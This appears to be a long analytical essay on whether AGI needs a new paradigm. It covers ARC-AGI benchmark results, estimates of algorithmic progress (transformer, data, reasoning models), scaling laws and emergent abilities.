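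AI Impacts objects more generally that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps have still been rare, so simplicity alone is a weak reason to expect one. Deep learning might also already be the simple algorithm, in which case it only has to be run on enough hardware. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that someone could have made years earlier, but he lists a few that did, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

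One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that several rivals to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it without substantially beating it. The reader took this to mean that all of them share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scaling. Another reader answered that the bottleneck might be a property of the whole approach, as Byrnes believes. The failure of similar designs to pull ahead is weak evidence about how a very different one would perform.

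### How long would a new idea take to find?

People often say that AGI needs a new paradigm and that it must therefore be far away. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacks the second half of that argument with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The post's figures match this formula:

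The chance of waiting longer than *t* years is *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*), where *a* is the number of years since the last comparable advance.

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. The rule is crude because its only information about AI is a date. The post treats these estimates as upper limits on the wait, since the field has far more researchers than before and AI is starting to help them.

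Another of Byrnes's readers was more sceptical, arguing that neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's core algorithm without finding it, so if language models stalled there would be no good reason to expect a replacement within five or ten years. Someone replied that cheaper compute is a reason. A human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. That much compute cost around $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later, which would let many more groups run experiments at the scale of a brain. Byrnes himself guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away.

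### Could a nearly finished design be almost useless?

Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work will take it to superintelligence. The "AI 2027" scenario, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, estimates that the same progress will take millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the brain-like method to reach superintelligence within two years of its first impressive result, and he would not rule out its getting there in a single training run.

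The number is so small because language models get a head start from imitating human text, so even a mediocre one can write a passable letter. A brain-like system would have to start from nothing. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more work. The new method would also attract hardly any attention or money until it could do things that language models can't.

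This account of how the third premise could be true is coherent, but it requires the new method to develop separately, and developers would have good reason to combine it with their existing systems. A reader who has modelled the brain thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that the difference lies in older parts of the brain, so AGI might be a language model with "extra stuff stapled" to it. Each addition would then be made to a product that was already useful. Similarly, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that the large labs won't risk much on new methods while scaling works. If scaling stops working, they will try the proposals they already have, find one that works and continue from where they were.

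AI Impacts considers whether AGI might be like a word processor, in that half of one is useless. But it notes that if an ideal AGI is much smarter than a person, the existence of people shows that partial versions can work.

Shah and colleagues make the best general argument against a jump from one idea. They argue that separate streams of research either limit one another or can replace one another, so a breakthrough in one has only a modest effect on the whole. Suppose a system has five abilities, which score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 out of 100. If a job requires all five, the system is only as good as its weakest ability, so it scores 40. A discovery that doubles that ability to 80 raises the overall score only to 50, because the next weakest now limits it. If the abilities can replace one another, the overall score is closer to an average, and the same discovery raises it from 60 to 68.

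The argument fails when only one bottleneck remains. If a job requires five abilities and a system scores 20, 95, 95, 95 and 95 on them, then raising the first score to 95 takes the whole system from 20 to 95. Years of steady work on the other four would have had no visible effect until then. But the system improves suddenly only if its weakest ability does. If that ability rises from 20 to 35 and then to 50, so does the system's overall score.

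Byrnes doubts that the new method's capability would rise slowly. He argues that anyone who expects smooth progress has to name a limit that would let the method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of one. In July 2026 he added that language models improved in a long series of steps largely because they depend on data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like system would not share. Compute is the obvious candidate for such a limit, and he can dismiss it only because he thinks one graphics chip is enough.

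It therefore matters a good deal whether today's systems have several serious weaknesses left or only one.

### Solving unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, who co-founded the nonprofit ARC Prize, has long argued that the AI industry confuses skill with intelligence. He thinks ever-larger models blurred the line between memorised abilities and the ability to deal with something new (The Decoder, *François Chollet on the end of scaling*). In an older remark, requoted in October, he said that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). As recently as 2025, he wrote in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

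His ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure what is missing. The third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and even discover what the goal is. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the model's number of actions on each level with that of a good first-time human player:

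*score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²*, up to a maximum of 1.

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, but in March the best model scored 0.37%. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
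| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 9 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 24 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | September 2 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November 5 | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November 10 | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November 17 | 95.8% | 100% |

Three companies' best models have now nearly solved the test, although smaller models still fail it badly. When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard, AI models made a lot of progress towards AGI in 2026.

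Part of the increase came from better tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. Astra reaches 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize introduced the second setup with Astra, so 62.7% is the fairer score to compare with GPT-5.6's 7.78% in July. That is still an eightfold increase in two months.

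Tools alone could not have produced this result. The Decoder describes an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a setup built by hand for one of the games, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's setup contains no advice about particular games, and it works on games the model has not seen.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that outsiders know too little about how the model works to tell whether the improvement came from a new idea or from more training of the usual kind. Chollet's narrow claim about pretraining may still hold, since the gains could have come from later stages of training. His suggestion that language models were a detour looks much weaker now that OpenAI's GPT line has beaten the typical person at a test he helped design to expose its limits.

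ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but does not call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, which most real problems lack.

### Learning from few examples

A person can often pick up a rule from two or three examples. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 test whether AI models can do the same. In each task, the model sees a few examples of one pattern of coloured squares turning into another, then has to apply the same rule to a new pattern. The best models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

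These scores don't prove that models learn as efficiently as people, because the models may have trained on similar tasks beforehand. A student who has practised on a million similar puzzles needs few examples to solve the next one. A Fast Company article, copied to the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, quotes a complaint that the labs' approach to ARC-AGI-2 amounted to "preemptive brute forcing", which means trying to guess every possible task in advance. In the same article, Chollet predicted that the same would happen with ARC-AGI-3, but at greater cost.

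ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. ARC Prize, which made it, found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to go on needing much more trial and error than humans even after they learned to solve the games. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions on each level. Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

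So the best models now learn quickly within a task, but they still need an enormous amount of text and practice beforehand. The ARC-AGI scores don't show that this need has shrunk, though it might be possible to shrink it. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Together with a neural network, it reached 31.53% in the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Both scores are far below those of the leading models, but the program shows how much a different method can do with almost no compute. The combination also fits Marcus's view that AI needs both kinds of method.

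### Symbols, rules and mathematical proofs

Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks alone are not enough. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and ordinary programming. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, he cited Apple research as proof that even reasoning models fail on problems outside the range of their training. The examples included the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with rings and pegs. After GPT-5 launched that August, he reported that it still struggled to follow the rules of chess.

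Mathematics has been the hardest test of this criticism. In 2025 a reader of *Foom & Doom 1* who worked with mathematics wrote that when asked for a nontrivial proof, o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, gave a false one more than 95% of the time. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reports that by the summer of 2026 Astra had solved ten open problems from a set OpenAI gave it, at little cost for each. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026) reports the reaction.

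A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written, so the claim that these systems always fail on unfamiliar problems is no longer tenable, at least in mathematics. The proofs also count against Byrnes's claim that imitation gives language models a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and against his prediction that they would remain research tools of the same kind as Google. His example of something valuable that people had long failed to find, the Riemann hypothesis, still holds.

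Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote in October that such results could be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that doesn't generalize beyond mathematics. The doubt is reasonable because developers can generate unlimited practice problems in a field where a computer can check the answers. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers it, since its games are not mathematics and OpenAI's models went from failing them to solving them in the same months. But success is also clear in a game, unlike in most office work.

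Marcus sees OpenAI's Astra as a vindication, because he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for almost a decade and Astra made them. While playing games, it wrote itself notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, how they moved and what to do in what order. When ARC Prize also let it run programs, it built a small maze solver for a game with guards, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. Marcus says the key question is how robust this ability is.

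He also says, in an interview covered by Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), that since late 2023 companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming, but that "nobody wants to admit it". In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which had more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs an instruction and the program carries it out.

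Marcus is right that progress did not come from scaling alone. But the rules in Claude Code do a different job from those in older symbolic AI. In the 1980s, engineers tried to write an expert's knowledge down as rules. In Claude Code, as Infobae points out, the model supplies the expertise, and the surrounding program manages permissions, tools and memory without containing any knowledge of the subject. Astra also devised its own notation. If the missing idea was to combine networks with symbols, the labs seem to be acquiring it piece by piece, partly through engineering and partly because the models have started to combine the two themselves.

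### Understanding the physical world

LeCun was unimpressed by the Riemann proof, which Elon Musk had taken as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. In a reply to Musk quoted by NDTV, LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, despite billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without being taught.

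One person answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. The first reply is fair, since a teenager learning to drive already knows how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do. But this is roughly LeCun's point, because children acquire that knowledge by watching and acting, then reuse it when they learn to drive. Billions of hours of driving data have not given machines the same knowledge, which suggests that more data of the same kind may not be enough.

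His comparison is not a controlled test, and ARC-AGI-3 cannot replace it, because the world models Astra builds there are of simple, turn-based games that respond the same way every time. Of the weaknesses discussed here, this one has the strongest case for needing a new method. But it blocks AGI only if the definition of AGI includes physical skills.

### Could continual learning be the last bottleneck?

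Language models lack continual learning because their weights normally stay fixed after training, so a model loses whatever it works out in one session unless another program saves it. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes contrasts this with how people learn to run a restaurant. He expects developers to prepare a language model for the job by training it on emails and files from many successful restaurants, or by having it practise in a simulated one. Human owners open the restaurant without either kind of preparation and learn as they go.

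The obvious test is to give a model a real job for six months and see whether it improves. Patel's language models fell short on this test. The ARC-AGI tests cover shorter periods, but they show how much a model can gain from better memory. At its low-effort setting, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes and 98.0% when OpenAI's setup also preserved its reasoning. Memory had been the only remaining bottleneck at that setting. Removing it took some engineering but no new theory of learning, and produced the kind of leap that Shah and colleagues' argument allows for.

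OpenAI is extending the same approach to longer work. Its programming tool, Codex, used to summarise a long session whenever the model ran out of room, and each summary could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep detailed notes and search everything it has seen. An assistant with perfect notes can do a great deal, but keeping notes is different from learning. A novice with an expert's notebook still has to look everything up, and a skill like judging which of two video clips will hold an audience cannot be written down.

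Anyone who leaves physical work out of the definition of general intelligence could now argue that continual learning is the only large gap left, in which case the bottleneck argument is little reassurance. Hassabis would disagree, because he lists more gaps, and Marcus might too, because he doubts that the new abilities are robust. Notes and searchable memory already partly make up for the lack of continual learning, and they improve with every release. A true solution would have to work better than they do, so its arrival should be less abrupt.

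Hanson's account of human evolution points towards a sudden jump here, although he offered it as an argument against such jumps. He thought culture did little for our ancestors until they could retain enough of what they learned and pass it on. An AI that retained what it learned on the job could immediately pass it to every other copy of itself, which no human culture has been able to do.

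## Has AI advanced through a few large ideas or many small ones?

If AGI needs another idea, the ideas behind AI's progress so far are the best available guide to how large it might be. Since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, researchers have published thousands of changes to how they design and train neural networks. The main studies of these changes measure how much compute better methods save, because a count of papers would give trivial changes the same weight as important ones.

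### How to separate better methods from more compute

The comparison starts from a fixed loss, which is a model's average error in predicting unseen text. If an older method needs 100 units of compute to reach that loss and a newer one needs 25, the newer method has a gain of 4:

*gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for the same loss*

Gains multiply, so a fourfold gain and a threefold gain make a twelvefold gain if neither reduces the other's effect. Researchers call the growth of this combined gain "algorithmic progress".

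Researchers can estimate the contribution of better methods in two ways. In an experiment, they train a model with and without a change and compare the results. This is more direct but costs too much to repeat at the size of a leading model. The cheaper way is to collect data on models that other people have trained, estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from compute, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure technical progress, as the part of growth that extra inputs do not explain. That remainder also includes anything the statistics left out, such as better training data.

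### An early estimate: half the compute every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the statistical method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They took a scaling law, in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters and more data, and assumed that better methods made each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year:

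*loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β*

"Effective" means the actual amount multiplied by the improvement in methods since a reference year, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. On this model, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Between 2014 and 2023, those halvings compounded to a gain of about 22,000 times. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it contributed more than methods did.

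They separately estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of 7.2. That is only about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two of the nine years of progress. The rest seems to have come from many smaller ideas.

But the formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, so it cannot show whether they improved in a few large jumps. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, the rates before and after differed markedly only if the change came at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They also found no gain as large as 10,000 between models in their data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho has since acknowledged another weakness, which is that the formula treats all laboratories as equally efficient at any given time. One critic calculates that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

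### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers and swapped out one improvement at a time, such as the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains from all the improvements since the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, would give a 21.7-fold gain, but a model that combined them gained only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlap. Even when the researchers allowed for better data and other things they had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

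They found much of the missing gain when they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the two curves to the scale of a typical notable training run in 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold gain.

The second large item is the balance between a model's size and its data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using extra compute to increase a model's parameters more than its training text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla outperformed one four times its size that had used about the same compute, because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text.

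| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other measured changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

This total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Better data or a long tail of small ideas could make up the difference.

The two studies disagree so much about the transformer because Ho and colleagues' formula applies the same percentage reduction in loss to every transformer. The transformer's gain is therefore almost the same at every size, 6.6 for a run of 10²² operations and 7.2 for one a thousand times larger. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, the formula counts that growth as part of the general progress from year to year.

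The figure of 352 relies on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations and the 2023 figure is for about 10²², so the curves have to hold over a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the total. They admit that hardly anyone has studied how to scale an LSTM well, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The exact number is therefore doubtful, but it is less doubtful that very few ideas account for most of the total.

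### Why a large idea can look small at first

Suppose a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 in a small experiment, and this factor doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute. After seven such increases, the factor is 192 (1.5 × 2⁷). If training compute grows fivefold a year, this takes ten years. A statistical study would show algorithmic progress of about 62% a year for the whole decade, even though all of it came from one idea at the start.

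Something similar has happened with real models. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that gain a further factor of two from mixture of experts, a technique that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year as they grow when measured against LSTMs, but does not rise at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

The error in Kaplan's rule went unnoticed for a similar reason. The two ways of balancing size and data nearly agree for small models but diverge for large ones. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that nobody corrected the rule sooner because the mistake mattered little until training runs became enormous, and because finding it took a series of very expensive runs.

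A method might even do worse than its rivals in small tests but better at larger scales. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. Researchers can still try a new kind of AI cheaply, but a small trial may not show how much it will matter.

### Where small ideas do most of the work

Small ideas look much more important in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record improved on the previous one by less than 5%. METR (2026) classified every record by how original its idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as updating a software library or adjusting a setting, together produced a 21-fold speedup. Deeper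 ideas contributed only the remaining 1.5-fold or so. They include the one idea that METR counts as a breakthrough, an optimiser called Muon, which developers of much larger models have since adopted.

Some of the shallow contributions relied on other people's deep work. One contributor gained 30% by switching to a newly released attention library, which took little originality, although writing the library had taken a good deal. The list also leaves out failures. Two of the most active contributors told METR in interviews that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

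The contest's rules also favour small ideas. Everyone starts with a transformer and has to keep the model about the same size, so an idea that helps only in a much larger model cannot win. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) found no clear case of an entry whose advantage grew strongly with scale. The contest's founder says some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models.

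Better data may be another source of slow, cumulative progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public collection of text for each stage from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer designs 3.7. The combined gain was about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying them would give.

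The experiment started from GPT-2, which already used a transformer, so it doesn't measure the transformer's contribution, the largest item in the table above. Gundlach also doubts that the text improved so much. He estimates that better text accounts for a gain of two to four times, and thinks the rest came from developers using data better, for example by not repeating the same text many times. But even on his lower estimate, the text improved through years of filtering, sorting and correcting, with no single discovery behind the gain.

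Patel and Han argue that the work on models was important, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle waiting for data. Fixing these problems may barely change the compute needed for a given loss, so the fixes hardly show up in efficiency studies. Without them, nobody could have trained a transformer large enough for its growing advantage to matter.

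At the frontier, all these gains are small compared with the growth in compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while the compute behind the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Methods mattered more below the frontier, where the major developers cut the compute needed for a modest score 50-fold.

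Ideas may still be important at the frontier. The regression compares models from the transformer era with one another, so any advantage the transformer gains with size appears as a benefit of compute. The study also largely misses reasoning, the most important new method of those years, because the best model in its final period, GPT-4.5, is not a reasoning model.

Estimates of the overall speed of progress differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that better methods make models about three times cheaper to run each year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the higher estimate depends on a few models that used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. These rates can't be used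 to tell how many ideas were involved, because a threefold annual gain could come from a hundred small changes or from one old idea that works better as models grow.

### Was the transformer a breakthrough?

The transformer combined several earlier ideas. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a fixed-length summary, which lost detail when the sentence was long. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network refer back to the original words and weight each by its relevance to the next word of the translation. By 2016 other researchers were using this method, called attention, to relate the words of a single text to one another.

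In 2017 a team of mostly Google researchers built the transformer, a network that relied on attention instead of reading word by word. They reused the shortcuts between layers that had made deep image-recognition networks trainable, and a recent technique for keeping the numbers inside a network stable. They also had to add information about word order, since the network no longer read in sequence. Their boldest step, removing word-by-word reading, let the transformer process all the words of a training text at the same time, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

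The transformer's first results were very good, but they didn't look like the start of a new era. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation network using 61 times less compute. The 2014 network had no attention, so that factor includes the gains from Bahdanau's attention mechanism, the transformer and anything else that improved in those three years.

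The transformer counts as a breakthrough only if it removed an obstacle that more work on LSTMs would not have removed. If the estimate of 352 is right, developers could in theory have caught up by training LSTMs with 352 times as much compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would have taken more than three and a half years, and longer for the largest models because the gap widens as models grow. In practice, developers would have struggled to use that much compute, since an LSTM must finish one word before it starts the next, however many chips are available. Investors might also have funded much less compute if the results had been worse.

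So the transformer was probably a breakthrough, even though most of its parts were already known. Scaling it up later made it far more valuable than anyone could have measured in 2017.

### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

The techniques behind reasoning models were also familiar. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that large language models solved more problems if the prompt included examples worked out step by step. Reinforcement learning is decades older, and programmers have long been able to check numerical answers automatically. OpenAI combined these in o1, which it released in preview in September 2024.

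The combination would have been hard to use much earlier. A model that never reaches a right answer never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that the combination began to work partly because language models could by then get some answers right before this training started. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar history, in which the company found that GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well and was led to train for that ability directly.

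Once base models were good enough, a simple method could improve their reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it gave a base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format. This stage of training used no human examples of reasoning, yet the model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71%.

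Scale made reasoning models possible, but larger pretraining runs do not explain the progress that followed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other post-training. The measurement is somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during those years and the test data is a small sample. But SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* supports a similar conclusion, reporting that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o.

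GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the nearest thing to a test of the old approach because it was a larger model without step-by-step reasoning. Many people found it disappointing, according to the Transformer newsletter article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Pretraining began to improve again in 2026, but reasoning had given developers a large improvement when more pretraining was giving them little.

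Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first shift to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run. Developers then multiplied the compute they spent on reinforcement learning. Reasoning models were therefore a breakthrough that depended on one kind of scaling and made another possible. Studies based on pretraining loss don't capture this breakthrough at all because, as OpenAI notes, step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

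### Does "many medium-sized breakthroughs" describe the record?

In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei says labs often find small improvements, which make compute about 1.2 times as effective, sometimes medium-sized ones (about 2 times), and "every once in a while" very large ones (about 10 times). On that scale, the transformer and reasoning are very large improvements, while mixture of experts and the corrected balance between model size and training data are medium-sized.

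The public record contains few other medium-sized gains in pretraining. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, have multiplied efficiency by less than 10. About three ideas worth a factor of two each would do that, while ten would multiply it by about 1,000. Byrnes adds that he is no expert on training language models, and the labs may have found other gains that they keep secret. But on the public evidence, Altman's phrase is a poor description of the history of pretraining, which looks more like one very large idea and a great many small ones.

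The phrase better describes advances that nobody can express as a saving in compute. Training on human preferences made models usable as assistants. Longer memory for text let them work on whole books and programs, and other methods taught them to handle images and use software tools. Each of these removed an obstacle, but none was as important as the transformer. Most of what Hassabis and others say is still missing, such as continual learning and long-term planning, would also be a new ability rather than a way to get an existing one with less compute.

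How large an idea seems also depends on when people judge it. Attention was a useful improvement to machine translation in 2014, and within a decade it was the basis of nearly every leading language model. If Altman is right that there is another architecture to find, it may first appear as a modest gain in a small experiment, and people could reasonably consider it a medium-sized idea for several years.

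## Do AI abilities rise smoothly or in jumps?

When researchers try out a new idea, they usually look first at its effect on pretraining loss. OpenAI has relied on this measure for years. Developers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

*loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)*

A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of 0. On OpenAI's current test, which uses the company's own program code, GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91, the same as a model that gave every correct token a probability of 40%. In 2026 an OpenAI model reached about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%. That model was solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which GPT-4 had been nowhere near doing, even though the difference in loss looks small.

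### What a scaling law predicts

Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute, data and parameters. Jared Kaplan and his colleagues showed this in 2020, in graphs that the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces. In its simplest form, a scaling law is:

*L = E + a ÷ C^b*

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants a and b to their measurements. The constant a sets how much removable loss there is, and b sets how fast extra compute removes it.

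If b is 0.15, ten times as much compute leaves 71% of the removable error, and a hundred times as much leaves 50%. Each tenfold increase costs far more than the last and removes less error. The curve is so regular that developers can fit it to small models and estimate a large model's loss before training it.

Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a forecast of overall strength doesn't show which abilities the model will have. OpenAI admits that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Abilities are hard to predict from loss partly because loss is an average over every token, and many tokens in a program are easy to guess.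 A model could stop making a rare mistake that breaks the program while its average loss hardly changed.

Loss also doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring objection

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected cases where abilities had not risen smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, but scores rose steeply at that size.

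A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, so a sum with a single wrong digit scores zero. The other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option above the others. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the models improved gradually with size. They also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

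This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter because people often have no use for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the outcome of one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing the task is then the success rate per step raised to the 50th power.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Task length completed half the time |
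|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 steps |

A grader who gives partial credit would see the model improve from 90% to 99%, while a user who needs the whole task done would see it go from one success in about 200 attempts to three in five. The jump comes from counting only complete successes, but the user can now delegate a job that wasn't worth delegating before. The last column shows that each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage.

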